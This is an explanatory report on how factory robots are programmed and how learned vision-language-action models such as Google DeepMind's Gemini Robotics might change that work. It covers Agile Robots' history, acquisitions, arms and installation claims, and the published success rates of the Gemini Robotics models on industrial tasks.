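# The Agile Robots and Google DeepMind partnership to run factory robots on Gemini Robotics models

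## How factory robots are programmed, and what a learned model would change

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves a tool, such as a gripper or a welding torch, through a sequence of movements. Factories operated about 5 million of them in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association. Germany has 469 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about three times the world average. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one job in one place. Over the past four years, researchers and companies have tried to replace part of that programming with models that learn movements from examples. The partnership between the Munich robot maker Agile Robots and Google DeepMind is part of that effort.

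Suppose a factory receives small steel brackets loose in a bin and needs them arranged in trays of twenty, all facing the same way, so that the next machine can weld them. People can do this without much thought, but it is difficult for a robot because each bracket in the bin lies differently.

### The programmed cell

A new robot arm is an incomplete machine until somebody adds a gripper or other tool, as Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) explain in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal. Many factories hire a system integrator, a firm that designs the workstation (the "cell"), chooses the gripper, writes the program and connects the arm to the machines around it.

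The integrator starts by making sure every bracket reaches the robot in the same position. A vibrating bowl feeder shakes the loose brackets up a spiral track, where hand-made guides turn them or knock them back into the bowl, so that every bracket leaving the track faces the same way. Each bracket then slides into a fixture, a metal nest that holds it in the same spot each time. A second fixture holds the tray.

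The programmer then teaches the arm its positions using a hand-held control box called a teach pendant. They press buttons to move the gripper to a point just above the nest, store that point, lower the gripper around the bracket, store that position, and continue to the tray. The finished program is a short list: go to A, descend to B, close the gripper, rise, go to slot one, open. Recording waypoints like this has been the standard method for decades, according to *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), and it requires someone who knows that model of robot and can stand next to it. Some arms also allow hand-guiding, where a person pushes the arm to each position. That takes less skill but still interrupts production. In offline programming, an engineer prepares the path on a computer from drawings of the part, so the robot can keep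 working.

The last part of the setup is a fence, which keeps people away from the arm. A conventional arm is fast and strong, and in this design it cannot see, so it will move to point B even if somebody's hand is there. Opening the gate in the fence stops the arm.

Rule-based control works extremely well for long runs of identical parts. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) gives typical figures for calibrated set-ups of 1,000 to 2,000 control cycles per second and repeatability to within a fraction of a millimetre. The cycle time, meaning the time a workstation has for one repetition of its task, hardly varies. When something goes wrong, a technician can usually find the cause, such as a jammed feeder. If the factory needs two million brackets, the cost of preparation adds very little to the price of each one.

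A factory still has to pay for integration when it needs only two thousand brackets. Integration generally costs four to five times as much as the robot, according to a rule of thumb from the MIT roboticist Julie Shah that Brown reports in *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*. *Models Matter* (2026) bases its cost estimate on a 2022 price of about $30,000 for a light research arm with a gripper and controller. At Shah's ratio, integration would add roughly $120,000 to $150,000, so most of the expense would be outside the arm.

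A new bracket with a longer flange brings back much of that expense, because the feeder needs new guides, the nest no longer fits, and the programmer has to teach and test the positions again. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that where product variants change often, the cost of repeated programming can cancel the flexibility the robot was supposed to provide. Minner warns in *How to Make Your First Robot Integration a Success* that even without a new product, small irregularities that a worker corrects without noticing can disrupt an automation project. Small sheet-metal firms in Belgium face the extreme case. In *Augmenting cobots for sheet-metal SMEs with 3D object recognition and localisation*, Cramer, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked on a line where any of 30 product variants might arrive next. They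 write that standard automation is too rigid and costly for such firms, so people still do the repetitive handling.

### Cameras and collaborative arms

Engineers had partial solutions to this problem before anyone proposed a general model. One uses a depth camera and a computer drawing of the bracket. Software matches the drawing to the camera's measurements to work out where a bracket lies and how it is turned, then selects a grasp from a stored list. This removes the need for a bowl feeder.

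Bare metal parts are hard to locate because reflections leave holes in the depth image or create false surfaces. In one early attempt by Cramer and colleagues, the software took 191 seconds and matched the drawing to the wrong place, perhaps because the pallet's planks resembled the long, thin workpiece.

Some existing systems do better, and newer ones should be judged against them. The system in *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap camera to pick small metal objects from densely filled bins at up to 600 picks an hour, with 96–99% of grasps succeeding over half-hour runs. But a system with a high grasp success rate can still fail to empty a bin. In *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and German research institutes, a drawing-based system succeeded in 229 of 231 grasps on three car parts but got stuck with about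 half the parts still in the bins, mainly because no stored grasp could reach them without a collision. A neural network that proposed grasps directly from the depth data emptied every bin, but it needed 986 attempts to pick 450 parts. Combining the two methods emptied every bin with far fewer failed grasps than the network alone. For the best results, an experienced user still had to spend 30 to 45 minutes marking suitable grasps for each new part.

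After taking the bracket out, the robot also has to put it into the tray the right way round. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026) includes a small test of this, in which the robot placed each of two kinds of machine part correctly ten times out of ten. It needed an average of 2.2 grasps per item for one part and 3.3 for the other.

Another partial answer is the collaborative arm, or cobot, designed to work near people. It is lighter and slower than a conventional arm, with rounded edges and sensors that detect contact. In a data set of 180 cobot models that Kube and colleagues summarise, half carry 5.5 kilograms or less. In suitable applications a cobot needs no fence, and a factory can move it to another job more easily. Annual cobot installations rose from 11,000 in 2017 to 55,000 in 2022.

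Many cobots measure the forces and torques on their joints or hand and react to them. The arm can stop when it bumps into a person, and if a bracket catches on the edge of its slot, the arm can back off a little and try again. A robot running a position program would keep pushing towards the stored point. Force sensing cannot find the bracket in the first place, however, so a cobot with taught positions depends on its fixtures as much as a fenced industrial robot does.

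### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce the movements in recorded examples. For the brackets it would go roughly like this:

1. A person steers the robot through the job by teleoperation, which means controlling it directly, for instance with a virtual-reality controller. A computer records the camera images, the position of the arm and the movement that the person commanded, many times a second. One complete recording of a bracket going from bin to tray is a demonstration.
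2. The person repeats this with brackets in many positions, near the walls of the bin, half buried, upside down.
3. Training software feeds the recorded images and arm positions into a neural network and compares the movement that comes out with the one the person made. It adjusts the network to shrink the difference, over and over, across all the demonstrations.
4. The robot then runs on its own. The network receives a fresh image, outputs a movement, receives the next image, and so on until the bracket is in its slot.

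Engineers call this basic form behavioural cloning. *LeRobot* (2026) explains that nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour, and that the robot does less risky experimenting than it would if it learned by trial and error. Nobody has to write down coordinates either. The teach pendant is a poor tool for recording demonstrations because its buttons produce halting, step-by-step motion, as *KUKAloha* (2026) describes.

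A well-known weakness of the method is that errors build on each other. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of where any demonstration went, the network receives an image unlike those it was trained on, and its next movement is likely to be worse. A common remedy, called DAgger, is to let the trained robot run, have a person supply the correct movement in the situations it reaches, and train again with those examples added. *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes this procedure.

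Training a robot for a narrow job can take very little data. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka in which a controller learned to pick up randomly placed motor parts from about eight minutes of recordings. Each of the other tasks took under twenty minutes of recordings. On a live production line, the robot then inserted and soldered 324 cables in just over five hours, and 322 of them held. Most of the robot cell remained conventional. An ordinary program decided the sequence, and the robot used taught movements where the work was predictable. The learned controllers handled only the steps where parts varied.

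### Vision-language-action models and the planner above them

A network trained in this way works for one bracket on one robot. A foundation model, by contrast, is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The relevant kind here is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. They hope it will already connect the word "bracket" with what a bracket looks like before it moves an arm.

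Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the general form as a probability:

π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), with Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

Here I stands for the camera images at time t, ℓ for the instruction ("put the brackets in the tray, holes to the left") and q for the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The output A is a chunk of the next h movements. Chunks help because a large model may run only a few times a second, while the arm needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. They also reduce the build-up of errors.

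A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, sensors and hands or grippers. The same instruction requires different movements from a two-finger gripper than from a five-finger hand. Developers therefore pool recordings from many robots. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million recordings from 22 embodiments. According to Kadam and Parsa, developers still normally train a model further on the target robot.

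Most VLA models respond to the current view and keep no record of earlier ones. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the German robotics company Sereact, adds that these models choose the next movement without evaluating where it might lead, so failures accumulate over a long task. For this reason, a second model, called an embodied reasoning model, interprets the scene, plans the steps and checks progress, while the VLA model or another controller handles the movements. If told to fill a tray and set aside bent brackets, the reasoning model would find an empty slot, send an instruction such as "place the left-hand bracket in slot four", check the result, and either repeat the step or go on. It can work slowly because the arm does not wait for it between small movements. *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's product page for its current models, describes the same division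 of labour.

### The same brackets with a model in control

In the second version of the cell, the bin stands next to the arm, with a camera above it and perhaps another on the wrist. The cell has no bowl feeder, nest or stored bracket positions. If the longer bracket arrives next month, the factory might only need to change an instruction or spend an afternoon recording new demonstrations. The cell would still need a suitable gripper, a safety system and a connection to the welding machine, so the integrator would keep much of the work.

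With a learned model, the factory gives up the assurance that the nest provided. A taught program succeeds because the fixture puts the bracket in the same place every time. The model produces a movement that resembles successful ones, and each attempt has some chance of failing. Engineers therefore measure a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task as the test defines it. If the rate is 99% and the cell handles a bracket every ten seconds, three or four attempts fail each hour. If failures are independent, only about 82% of the twenty-slot trays are completed without one. A missed grasp may take only a few seconds to fix, since the robot can try again. A bracket that goes in backwards and reaches the welder is more serious and may require an intervention, in which a person corrects, restarts or takes over from the robot. Interventions reduce the labour that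 the robot was meant to save.

Kim and colleagues also trained a VLA model on their motor parts, using the same data as for their own controllers. It reached the parts reliably but often gripped them at the wrong angle, whereas their specialised controller succeeded more than 99% of the time. More training data does not necessarily make a VLA model reliable. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted one to a single job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, putting a bag of accessories into a carton. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth. They also installed fixtures and light panels to keep the surroundings constant, although a learned model is supposed to make such preparation unnecessary. The final success rate still fell short of their expectations.

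Neither study tested the bracket job, and a more capable model might do better on both studies' tests. But their results suggest that the mixed design is the sensible starting point for a factory, with a learned model handling the jumbled bin and ordinary programming used wherever the positions are known.

Agile Robots (2026) announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind on 24 March to combine DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with Agile's industrial robots. The companies plan to start with industrial and manufacturing tasks and to use data from real operations to improve the models.

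## Agile Robots and its machines, 2018 to early 2026

Agile Robots was about eight years old when it announced the partnership. By then it sold robot arms, a five-fingered hand, mobile robots for moving goods and software to run them together, and had just added a humanoid. It had developed some of these machines itself and bought the makers of others.

### Origins at the German Aerospace Center

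Agile Robots is a spin-off of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Germany's national research centre for aviation and space. Zhaopeng Chen, now the chief executive, studied engineering in China and earned a doctorate at DLR, where he became deputy director of a laboratory for robot hands. He and a fellow DLR researcher, Peter Meusel, founded the company in 2018 with eight colleagues, according to its own history, *Pushing boundaries. Constantly*. DLR's page about the spin-off, *Agile Robots*, gives 2017 as the founding year.

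DLR's robotics institute has worked on light arms for more than 20 years, aiming to build one that can lift its own weight. The DLR light-weight robot has seven joints, like a human arm, and carries its electronics inside. SARA, a more recent DLR arm, also has seven joints and uses torque control. A sensor in each joint of such an arm measures the twisting load, and the controller subtracts the load that the arm's own weight and motion should cause. The rest comes from outside contact, so the arm can give way to a push or press a part into place with a chosen force.

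The founders' most direct technical inheritance is the DLR/HIT Hand II, a robot hand that Chen and Meusel both worked on. DLR developed it with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. *Multisensory Five-Finger Dexterous Hand* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2008), a robotics conference paper, presented the hand. *Five-finger dextrous robot hand DLR/HIT hand II* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2009) explains that each of its five identical fingers has four joints but only three independent movements, because a steel coupling makes the fingertip bend together with the joint before it. DLR mounted the hand on Space Justin, a robot for remote work in space, which a person steers while software helps to plan the grasp. Chen and Meusel based an earlier company, Wessling Robotics, on Chen's work on hands.

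DLR also built whole humanoids. According to DLR's *Agile Justin* (2016), Agile Justin had two seven-joint arms and two twelve-joint hands on a mobile platform, with torque sensors in the joints and a touch-sensitive skin. Ciupek's *GTC in Berlin* (2026) traces Agile Robots' present pace of development to a DLR humanoid.

### Investors and factories in two countries

In 2019, Agile Robots released its first robot arm, Diana 7, and opened its first factory, in China. Its early backers included the Chinese branch of the venture firm Sequoia and the Asian investor Hillhouse. It raised more than $130 million in 2020 and another $220 million in September 2021 (Agile Robots, 2021). SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the 2021 round, which valued the company at more than $1 billion. Two electronics makers, Xiaomi and a Foxconn subsidiary, also took part. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies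 for investors, lists a further $30 million round in April 2022, led by Foxconn. It puts the company's total disclosed funding by then at between $270 million and $380 million, depending on the source.

In those years the company presented itself as both German and Chinese. Euronews (2021) called it a "German-Chinese startup" with dual headquarters in Munich and Beijing, and the company's Beijing subsidiary announced the 2021 funding round. It now describes itself as a German company with a regional headquarters in Beijing. Sacra reports that Chinese investors hold only a single-digit percentage of the shares.

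China has nevertheless been central to its manufacturing. In an older brochure for Diana 7, Agile Robots described series production in China, where customers used the arm to fit components into smartphones, tablets and PCs. The company added factories in Kaufbeuren, Bavaria, in 2022 and in Chennai, India, in 2024. It lists production sites in Beijing, Kunshan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, and offices in three other Chinese cities.

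Revenue reached about €200 million, but sources disagree on how fast it grew. Agile Robots (2025) said in November 2025 that revenue had doubled every year since the founding. Demaitre (2025), in *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid*, reports that Chen said it had doubled in four years. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by sixteen over that period. Sacra estimates that revenue grew 51% in 2025. It also puts gross margin in 2024 at about 32%, which is typical of a business that sells and installs hardware, and research spending at about €83 million.

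### Franka Emika and the other acquisitions

Agile Robots' most important purchase for robot learning was Franka Emika, a Munich company founded in 2016 that made a light, force-sensitive arm called Panda. Franka filed for insolvency in August 2023 after failing to secure further financing, as Feigl (2023) reported in *Agile Robots acquires Franka Emika*. Franka blamed "irreconcilable shareholder differences", according to The Robot Report. Agile Robots (2023) announced on 2 November that it was taking over the business, with the approval of the creditors' committee, and planned to keep its roughly 100 employees. It said it aimed to offer a wider range of products, strengthen sales abroad and continue research.

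The companies did not disclose the price. Automation Expo's *Franka Emika robotics company sold to competitor Agile Robots*, a trade-site item citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, puts it at €28.5 million and lists the German robot maker Neura Robotics among the losing bidders. Later that month, Franka Emika became Franka Robotics, as Odeh (2023) announced in *Franka Emika renames to Franka Robotics GmbH*.

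Franka's arms are common in university laboratories because researchers can program them at a very low level. The Franka Control Interface accepts commands for each joint's position, speed or torque 1,000 times a second. Laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Oxford use the arms, and recordings from them appear in the Open X-Embodiment collection. DeepMind has also used Franka arms.

Sacra concludes from this that Agile Robots owns the hardware on which much of the next generation of robot AI is being developed, and that academic research will improve models the company can then sell. The first conclusion is fair, but the second is weaker, because buying the maker of an arm does not bring ownership of the recordings a university made with it, and competitors can also train on the public collections. Agile Robots did gain an arm that researchers already know, engineers who understand what researchers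 need, and a way to get its own arm, Diana 7, into the same laboratories. In February 2025 Franka extended its interface to Diana 7, which reaches further and carries more than Franka's arm, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Now compatible with FCI* (2025). Researchers can therefore send Diana 7 the same kinds of command, although a model trained on a Franka arm would still need adapting.

The other purchases took the company from arms towards complete factories:

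- **Mobile robots.** In October 2023 Agile Robots became majority owner of idealworks, which the carmaker BMW had set up in late 2020 to automate the movement of goods in production. idealworks (2023) described its products as a mobile robot called iw.hub, an operating system for such robots and AnyFleet, a platform for running them. On 16 September 2025 Agile Robots (2025) announced that it had bought the remaining shares.
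- **Special machinery.** Also in 2023 it took a majority stake in BÄR Automation, a German firm that builds tailored systems, including driverless transport vehicles, for large manufacturers.
- **Speech.** In 2025 it bought audEERING, which develops software to analyse the human voice. The stated purpose was easier communication between people and robots.
- **Factory engineering.** In November 2025 it agreed to buy thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, part of the German industrial group thyssenkrupp. The unit designs custom machinery to automate the making of particular products, according to Robotics and Automation News' *thyssenkrupp to sell Automation Engineering to Agile Robots*, and the sale still needed regulatory approval. All About Industries reports that the unit's long relationships with carmakers were a deciding factor. It now operates as Krause Automation.

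The addition of Krause changes the company's position most. Robot makers usually leave integration, which accounts for most of the customer's spending, to another firm. Agile Robots can now do more of that work itself. If learned models still need a largely conventional cell, as the trials at Neuromeka and Siemens suggest, integration skills will be as useful to the partnership as the robot arms.

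### The arms

Agile Robots sells two main families of its own robot arms. The figures below come from the company's March 2026 brochures, *Diana 7* and *Thor series*.

| Arm | Joints | Payload | Reach | Joint torque sensors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana 7 | 7 | 7 kg | 923 mm | In all seven joints | Delicate electronics assembly, medium-duty car parts, research |
| Thor 3 | 6 | 3 kg | 600 mm | None listed | Light, precise assembly in small spaces |
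| Thor 7 | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | None listed | Medium-duty work |
| Thor 7 Pro | 6 | 7 kg | 900 mm | Yes | Work that needs force control |
| Thor 12 | 6 | 12 kg | 1,300 mm | None listed | Heavier assembly, loading machines |
| Thor 20 | 6 | 20 kg | 1,700 mm | None listed | Loading, unloading, stacking pallets |

Diana 7 has seven joints, one more than an arm needs to bring a tool to any position and angle within reach. The extra joint lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still, which helps in a crowded cell. The arm weighs 28 kilograms, four times its payload, so it is some way short of DLR's old goal. It returns to a stored point to within 0.05 millimetres and controls force to 0.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-gram object.

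At a trade show in June 2026, the company demonstrated Diana 7 on car wiring and Thor 7 Pro on engine cylinder heads (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Torque sensing is useful in the cylinder-head job, for example, because the robot monitors the force as it lowers the part, and an unusual force indicates that the part is not seated properly. A camera might miss this once the arm blocks its view.

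The Thor brochure does not support Sacra's statement that every joint across the company's hardware contains a torque sensor. It describes joint torque sensors only for Thor 7 Pro, an upgrade of Thor 7 that is six kilograms heavier and has a lower top speed. The other Thor arms can detect a collision, which is much simpler than controlling force. Recordings from an arm without torque sensors give a learned model less information about contact.

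Agile Robots' undated product page, *Powerful versatility*, lists Thor 3 as available only in the Asia-Pacific region and marks Thor 20 as "coming soon". A smaller cobot, Yu 5 Industrial, has six joints with torque sensors and carries five kilograms, according to *Agile Robots Thor Series*, a page by the reseller Robotics Center.

### The hand, the mobile robots and the software

The Agile Hand closely resembles the one that Chen and Meusel worked on at DLR. Agile Robots' *Human like dexterity* again specifies five identical fingers, now with 21 joints in total and 15 or 16 independent movements. Every motor-driven joint has torque and position sensors. The hand weighs 1.5 kilograms, so on a Diana 7 it would leave at most 5.5 kilograms for the object. Each fingertip can press with 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram. The hand therefore suits screws, switches and small parts better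 than castings. For the steel brackets in the earlier example, a two-finger gripper would probably be simpler and sturdier.

The iw.hub carries loads around a factory, moving up to 1,000 kilograms at up to 8 kilometres an hour, according to Sacra. It navigates among people and forklifts without tracks or markers. More than 850 work in BMW's plants. Because it has no arm, it can deliver a bin of brackets to the cell but can't pick brackets out of the bin.

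AgileCore is the software that connects all this. It controls robots, cameras, grippers and mobile robots from several manufacturers through one interface, and it tracks measures such as cycle time. An assistant called AgileAI uses language models to help with programming. In the example in Agile Robots' *Everything connected*, a user asks for a metal block to be put into a cutting machine, and the assistant prepares a task that the user can adjust by hand. So Agile Robots already had a product that turned plain language into robot tasks before the partnership. As described, though, AgileAI writes a program in advance, while a VLA model chooses each movement from new camera images. The company also advertises robots that learn from their mistakes and refine their own grasping, but it has published no measurements of how much they improve.

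### Agile ONE

Agile Robots presented its first humanoid, Agile ONE, on 19 November 2025. It stands 174 centimetres tall, weighs 69 kilograms, carries up to 20 kilograms and walks at 2 metres a second, according to heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*. It has cameras, laser scanners and speech recognition. Its 21-joint hands measure force in the joints and touch at the fingertips. Lights around the eyes blink to confirm that it has understood an instruction, and a screen on the chest shows its status.

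The company intends Agile ONE to fetch and carry materials, pick and place parts, load machines, use tools and do fine handling. An arm or a mobile robot can also do most of these jobs, one at a time. The case for a humanoid is that it could walk from one job to the next. Bergmeier (2026), in *Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications*, describes it as a supplement to existing automation for tasks that have been hard to standardise. At the launch, Agile Robots planned full production in Bavaria from early 2026 and gave no price or production target.

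Chen described the company's AI to Demaitre as three layers. The top layer, "slow thinking", plans a task step by step. The middle layer handles single actions, such as grasping or opening a gate, and has to react quickly. The lowest layer runs at high frequency and controls fine movements, such as where each finger goes. The top two layers correspond roughly to DeepMind's embodied reasoning and VLA models, which would therefore fit into a structure Agile Robots had already chosen. The lowest layer depends heavily on the particular hand and is the hardest to get from an outside supplier.

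Chen described the training data as a "data pyramid", with teleoperation and recordings from real operations at the base, simulated data above them, and videos and images at the top. Agile Robots' *The next evolution in Physical AI* says the company gathers some of this data at "data farms", where people operate robots or record their own movements. The company calls its industrial data set one of the largest in Europe, but outsiders cannot check this because it has not published the number of hours or demonstrations, the tasks they cover or the share that comes from customers' production lines. The launch material also did not include a success rate for any task.

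Chen also told Demaitre that "models have to be self-trained" and that hardware and software should be developed together in-house. Four months later, the company announced it would integrate DeepMind's models. This was a noticeable change of emphasis, though the two positions are compatible if Agile Robots adapts a DeepMind model with its own data or uses different models for different jobs.

### What the 20,000 installations are

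In announcing the partnership, Chen cited "over 20,000 robotics solutions worldwide" as proof that the company could automate at scale (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026, *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*). The number has appeared in nearly every account of the company since, and it is the main reason to think that Agile Robots could supply DeepMind with unusually large amounts of factory data.

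Reports count Agile Robots' installations in different units. Demaitre wrote of "systems" in November 2025, and Robotics and Automation News of "robotic systems" the following June. In September, Koetsier (2026) used "automation systems" in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*. By November, the German news agency dpa was reporting more than 20,000 "automation solutions" in use, in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbewertung*. Agile Robots has not published a definition of any of these terms. A solution could be one arm, one mobile robot or a whole cell with several arms.

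The number also stayed the same for a year in which, according to Koetsier, the company aimed to ship thousands of units. It is evidently a minimum, and the true count may be well above it.

Sacra reports that the total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, partly because of the iw.hub fleet at BMW. But if the count rose from about 10,000 to 20,000, the roughly 850 robots at BMW account for less than a tenth of the increase. New sales are unlikely to explain the rest. Even at $30,000 each, the low end of Sacra's price range for Franka's earlier arm, 10,000 arms would bring in $300 million in six months, and Sacra estimates revenue of $339 million for all of 2025. Many of the units may be much cheaper than an arm, or the company may have begun counting machines that its subsidiaries had installed earlier. The second explanation is plausible at least for idealworks, since Agile Robots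 became its sole owner in September 2025.

Public information about where the machines are used is incomplete. The company has focused on carmaking and consumer electronics, and dpa also lists health care and logistics among its customers' industries. BMW has the iw.hubs in its plants, and Chinese electronics factories have used Diana 7 since its early days. Sacra names BMW and Foxconn as the most visible customers. Agile Robots has not published a breakdown by country, industry, customer or type of machine. It has not said how many of the 20,000 are still running, whether that figure includes Franka arms in university laboratories, or how many installations came with the companies it bought.

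The world's factories operate about 5 million industrial robots, and the Danish cobot maker Universal Robots has shipped more than 110,000 arms, by Sacra's count. Even if all 20,000 solutions were robot arms, that would be a respectable number for a young company but a small part of the market.

Sacra goes further and treats the figure as a "20,000-unit installed base generating real-world industrial data". Agile Robots has published nothing that supports so broad a reading. A mobile robot's record of its route through a BMW plant would do little to teach an arm to insert a plug. An arm that repeats a taught program produces thousands of nearly identical recordings, and only if somebody has installed a camera and the customer allows the data to leave the factory. Agile Robots has not disclosed how many arms work on varied tasks with cameras running and permission to record, which is the number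 that would matter to DeepMind.

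## The Gemini Robotics models before the partnership, March 2025 to March 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, developed the models that the partnership would put into Agile Robots' machines, and released three rounds of them in 2025. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, announced the first two on 12 March in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025). Gemini Robotics is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and Gemini Robotics-ER is an embodied reasoning model. In June, DeepMind released a VLA model that runs entirely on the robot, and in September it released version 1.5 of the original two. All of them build on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text, images and other media.

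Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, so these versions are out of date and the 2025 scores probably understate what a customer could get today. Version 2 keeps the basic design, which pairs a reasoning model with a VLA model.

### Pointing, grasping and writing code

Gemini Robotics-ER started from Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's faster general models, according to Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*. It outputs text. If a developer gives it a camera image and asks where a mug's handle is, it returns two numbers, each from 0 to 1,000, that locate a point in the image. For a grasp from above, it adds an angle for the gripper. It can also draw a box around an object or estimate its size and position in three dimensions.

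A developer can turn these answers into movement by giving the model a list of commands that the robot accepts, such as "open gripper" or "move gripper to this position". The model then writes a short program using those commands. *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) shows a general Gemini model doing this to put a banana in a bowl. In one run the right arm could not reach the bowl, so the model wrote a new plan in which the left arm moved the bowl closer. Agile Robots was among the first outside testers of DeepMind's models, according to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025). The company's AgileAI assistant also writes robot programs.

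The method worked about half the time in simulation and less often on a real robot. DeepMind's first technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025), describes 50 simulated attempts at each of seven tasks. Gemini Robotics-ER completed 53% of them, against 27% for ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it never put a toy lion in a box and closed the flaps. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, its average success rate was 25%. It failed all nine attempts to fold a dress, mostly because its grasps were too imprecise.

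The researchers then put ten demonstrations into the model's prompt as text and had it write gripper positions directly. The average success rate on the real robot rose to 65%. Generating text is still an indirect way to control a robot hand, and DeepMind used a separate model for fine movement.

### A large model in the data centre and a small one on the robot

The VLA model outputs the movements itself. Large models respond slowly and need special hardware, so DeepMind split this one in two. The larger part, the backbone, runs in a data centre and processes the camera images and the instruction. It is a distilled version of Gemini Robotics-ER, meaning a smaller model trained to reproduce Gemini Robotics-ER's answers. This cut the response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The smaller part, the decoder, runs on the robot's own computer. It produces the movements and compensates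 for the backbone's delay.

The full system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into movements, but the robot still receives 50 movements a second because the model outputs them in chunks. Each movement lasts 20 milliseconds, so the robot carries out 12 or 13 while it waits for the next chunk. A chunk therefore has to contain at least 13 movements, or the arm would pause.

The arm always works from a slightly old image. A gripper moving at half a metre a second covers about 12 centimetres in a quarter of a second. The delay hardly matters when the robot is reaching across a table, but it does when a bracket catches on the edge of its slot. An arm with torque sensors can react to contact far sooner through its own controller. *Gemini Robotics* therefore says that, depending on the hardware and surroundings, a VLA model needs to work with conventional low-level controllers that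 limit forces and prevent collisions.

The report's summary of the model lists text and images as inputs and does not mention force. The training data included robot sensor readings of an unspecified kind. If the model receives no force measurements, the torque sensors in an arm such as Diana 7 would help the lower-level controller, but the model would have to judge contact from the images.

Relying on a data centre also means that a network fault can stop the robot. In June, DeepMind offered an alternative that runs on the robot itself, which Parada (2025) describes as efficient in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. It was the first of DeepMind's VLA models that outside developers could train further. According to ETCentric's *Google Gemini Robotics On-Device Controls Robots Locally*, Google said that the model adapted to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations.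 This arrangement is attractive for a factory, although each type of robot needed its own version of the model.

### What the first model learned, and from how much data

DeepMind collected its demonstrations on ALOHA 2, a low-cost research station with an arm on each side of a small table. Over 12 months, people steered a fleet of these robots through thousands of different tasks and recorded thousands of hours of movement. The researchers added web documents, computer code, pictures, video and questions about physical scenes so that the model would keep its general knowledge while learning to move.

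They tested the model on 20 tasks from this collection, including folding trousers and opening a glasses case. With no further training, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them. Inserting a shoelace was still very difficult.

For longer and more delicate jobs, the researchers recorded another 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per job and trained the model further. Its success rate then averaged 79% across six jobs. It succeeded in all 20 trials of packing a lunch box, which takes more than two minutes and includes closing a zip. The same network never succeeded at any of the six jobs when it learned only from the demonstrations for those jobs, without the earlier, broader training.

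Short tasks needed much less training data. The researchers took eight pieces of the longer jobs, such as drawing a card or sealing a container, and gave the original model at most 100 demonstrations of each, or 15 minutes to an hour of recording. Its success rate passed 70% on seven of the eight. For the easier tasks, competing models learned just as well from the same recordings.

This result would interest a factory that gets a new bracket every month, since 100 demonstrations can be recorded in an afternoon. But each success rate came from only ten trials. A robot that succeeds in seven of ten trials could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. Even at 70%, it would fail on three brackets in ten and need someone beside it all day.

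### Four industrial tasks on Franka arms

The most relevant experiment for Agile Robots is a small one near the end of the first report. DeepMind took the model that had learned on ALOHA 2 and adapted it to two other robots. One was Apollo, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik. The other consisted of two Franka arms with simple two-finger grippers. The researchers chose four tasks for the Franka arms because of their relevance to industry:

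- **Hanging up a roll of tape.** One arm picks up the tape and passes it to the other, which hangs it on a hook on a workshop wall.
- **Inserting a plug.** One arm holds a socket still while the other pushes in a British mains plug, which turns on a light.
- **Fitting a round belt.** The arms stretch a floppy rubber belt over two pulleys.
- **Fitting a timing belt.** One arm pulls a spring-loaded handle with a force of about 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms, to make room for the belt on its pulleys.

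The two belt tasks come from a standard test board that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed to compare assembly robots.

DeepMind ran 20 trials of each task, starting from arrangements like those in the training data. The model succeeded in an average of 63% of trials, or about 50 of 80. That was respectable for what the researchers called preliminary experiments, since nearly all of its training had been on a different and much lighter robot. But it was far below what production requires and what Kim and colleagues' narrower controllers achieved on a different job at Neuromeka.

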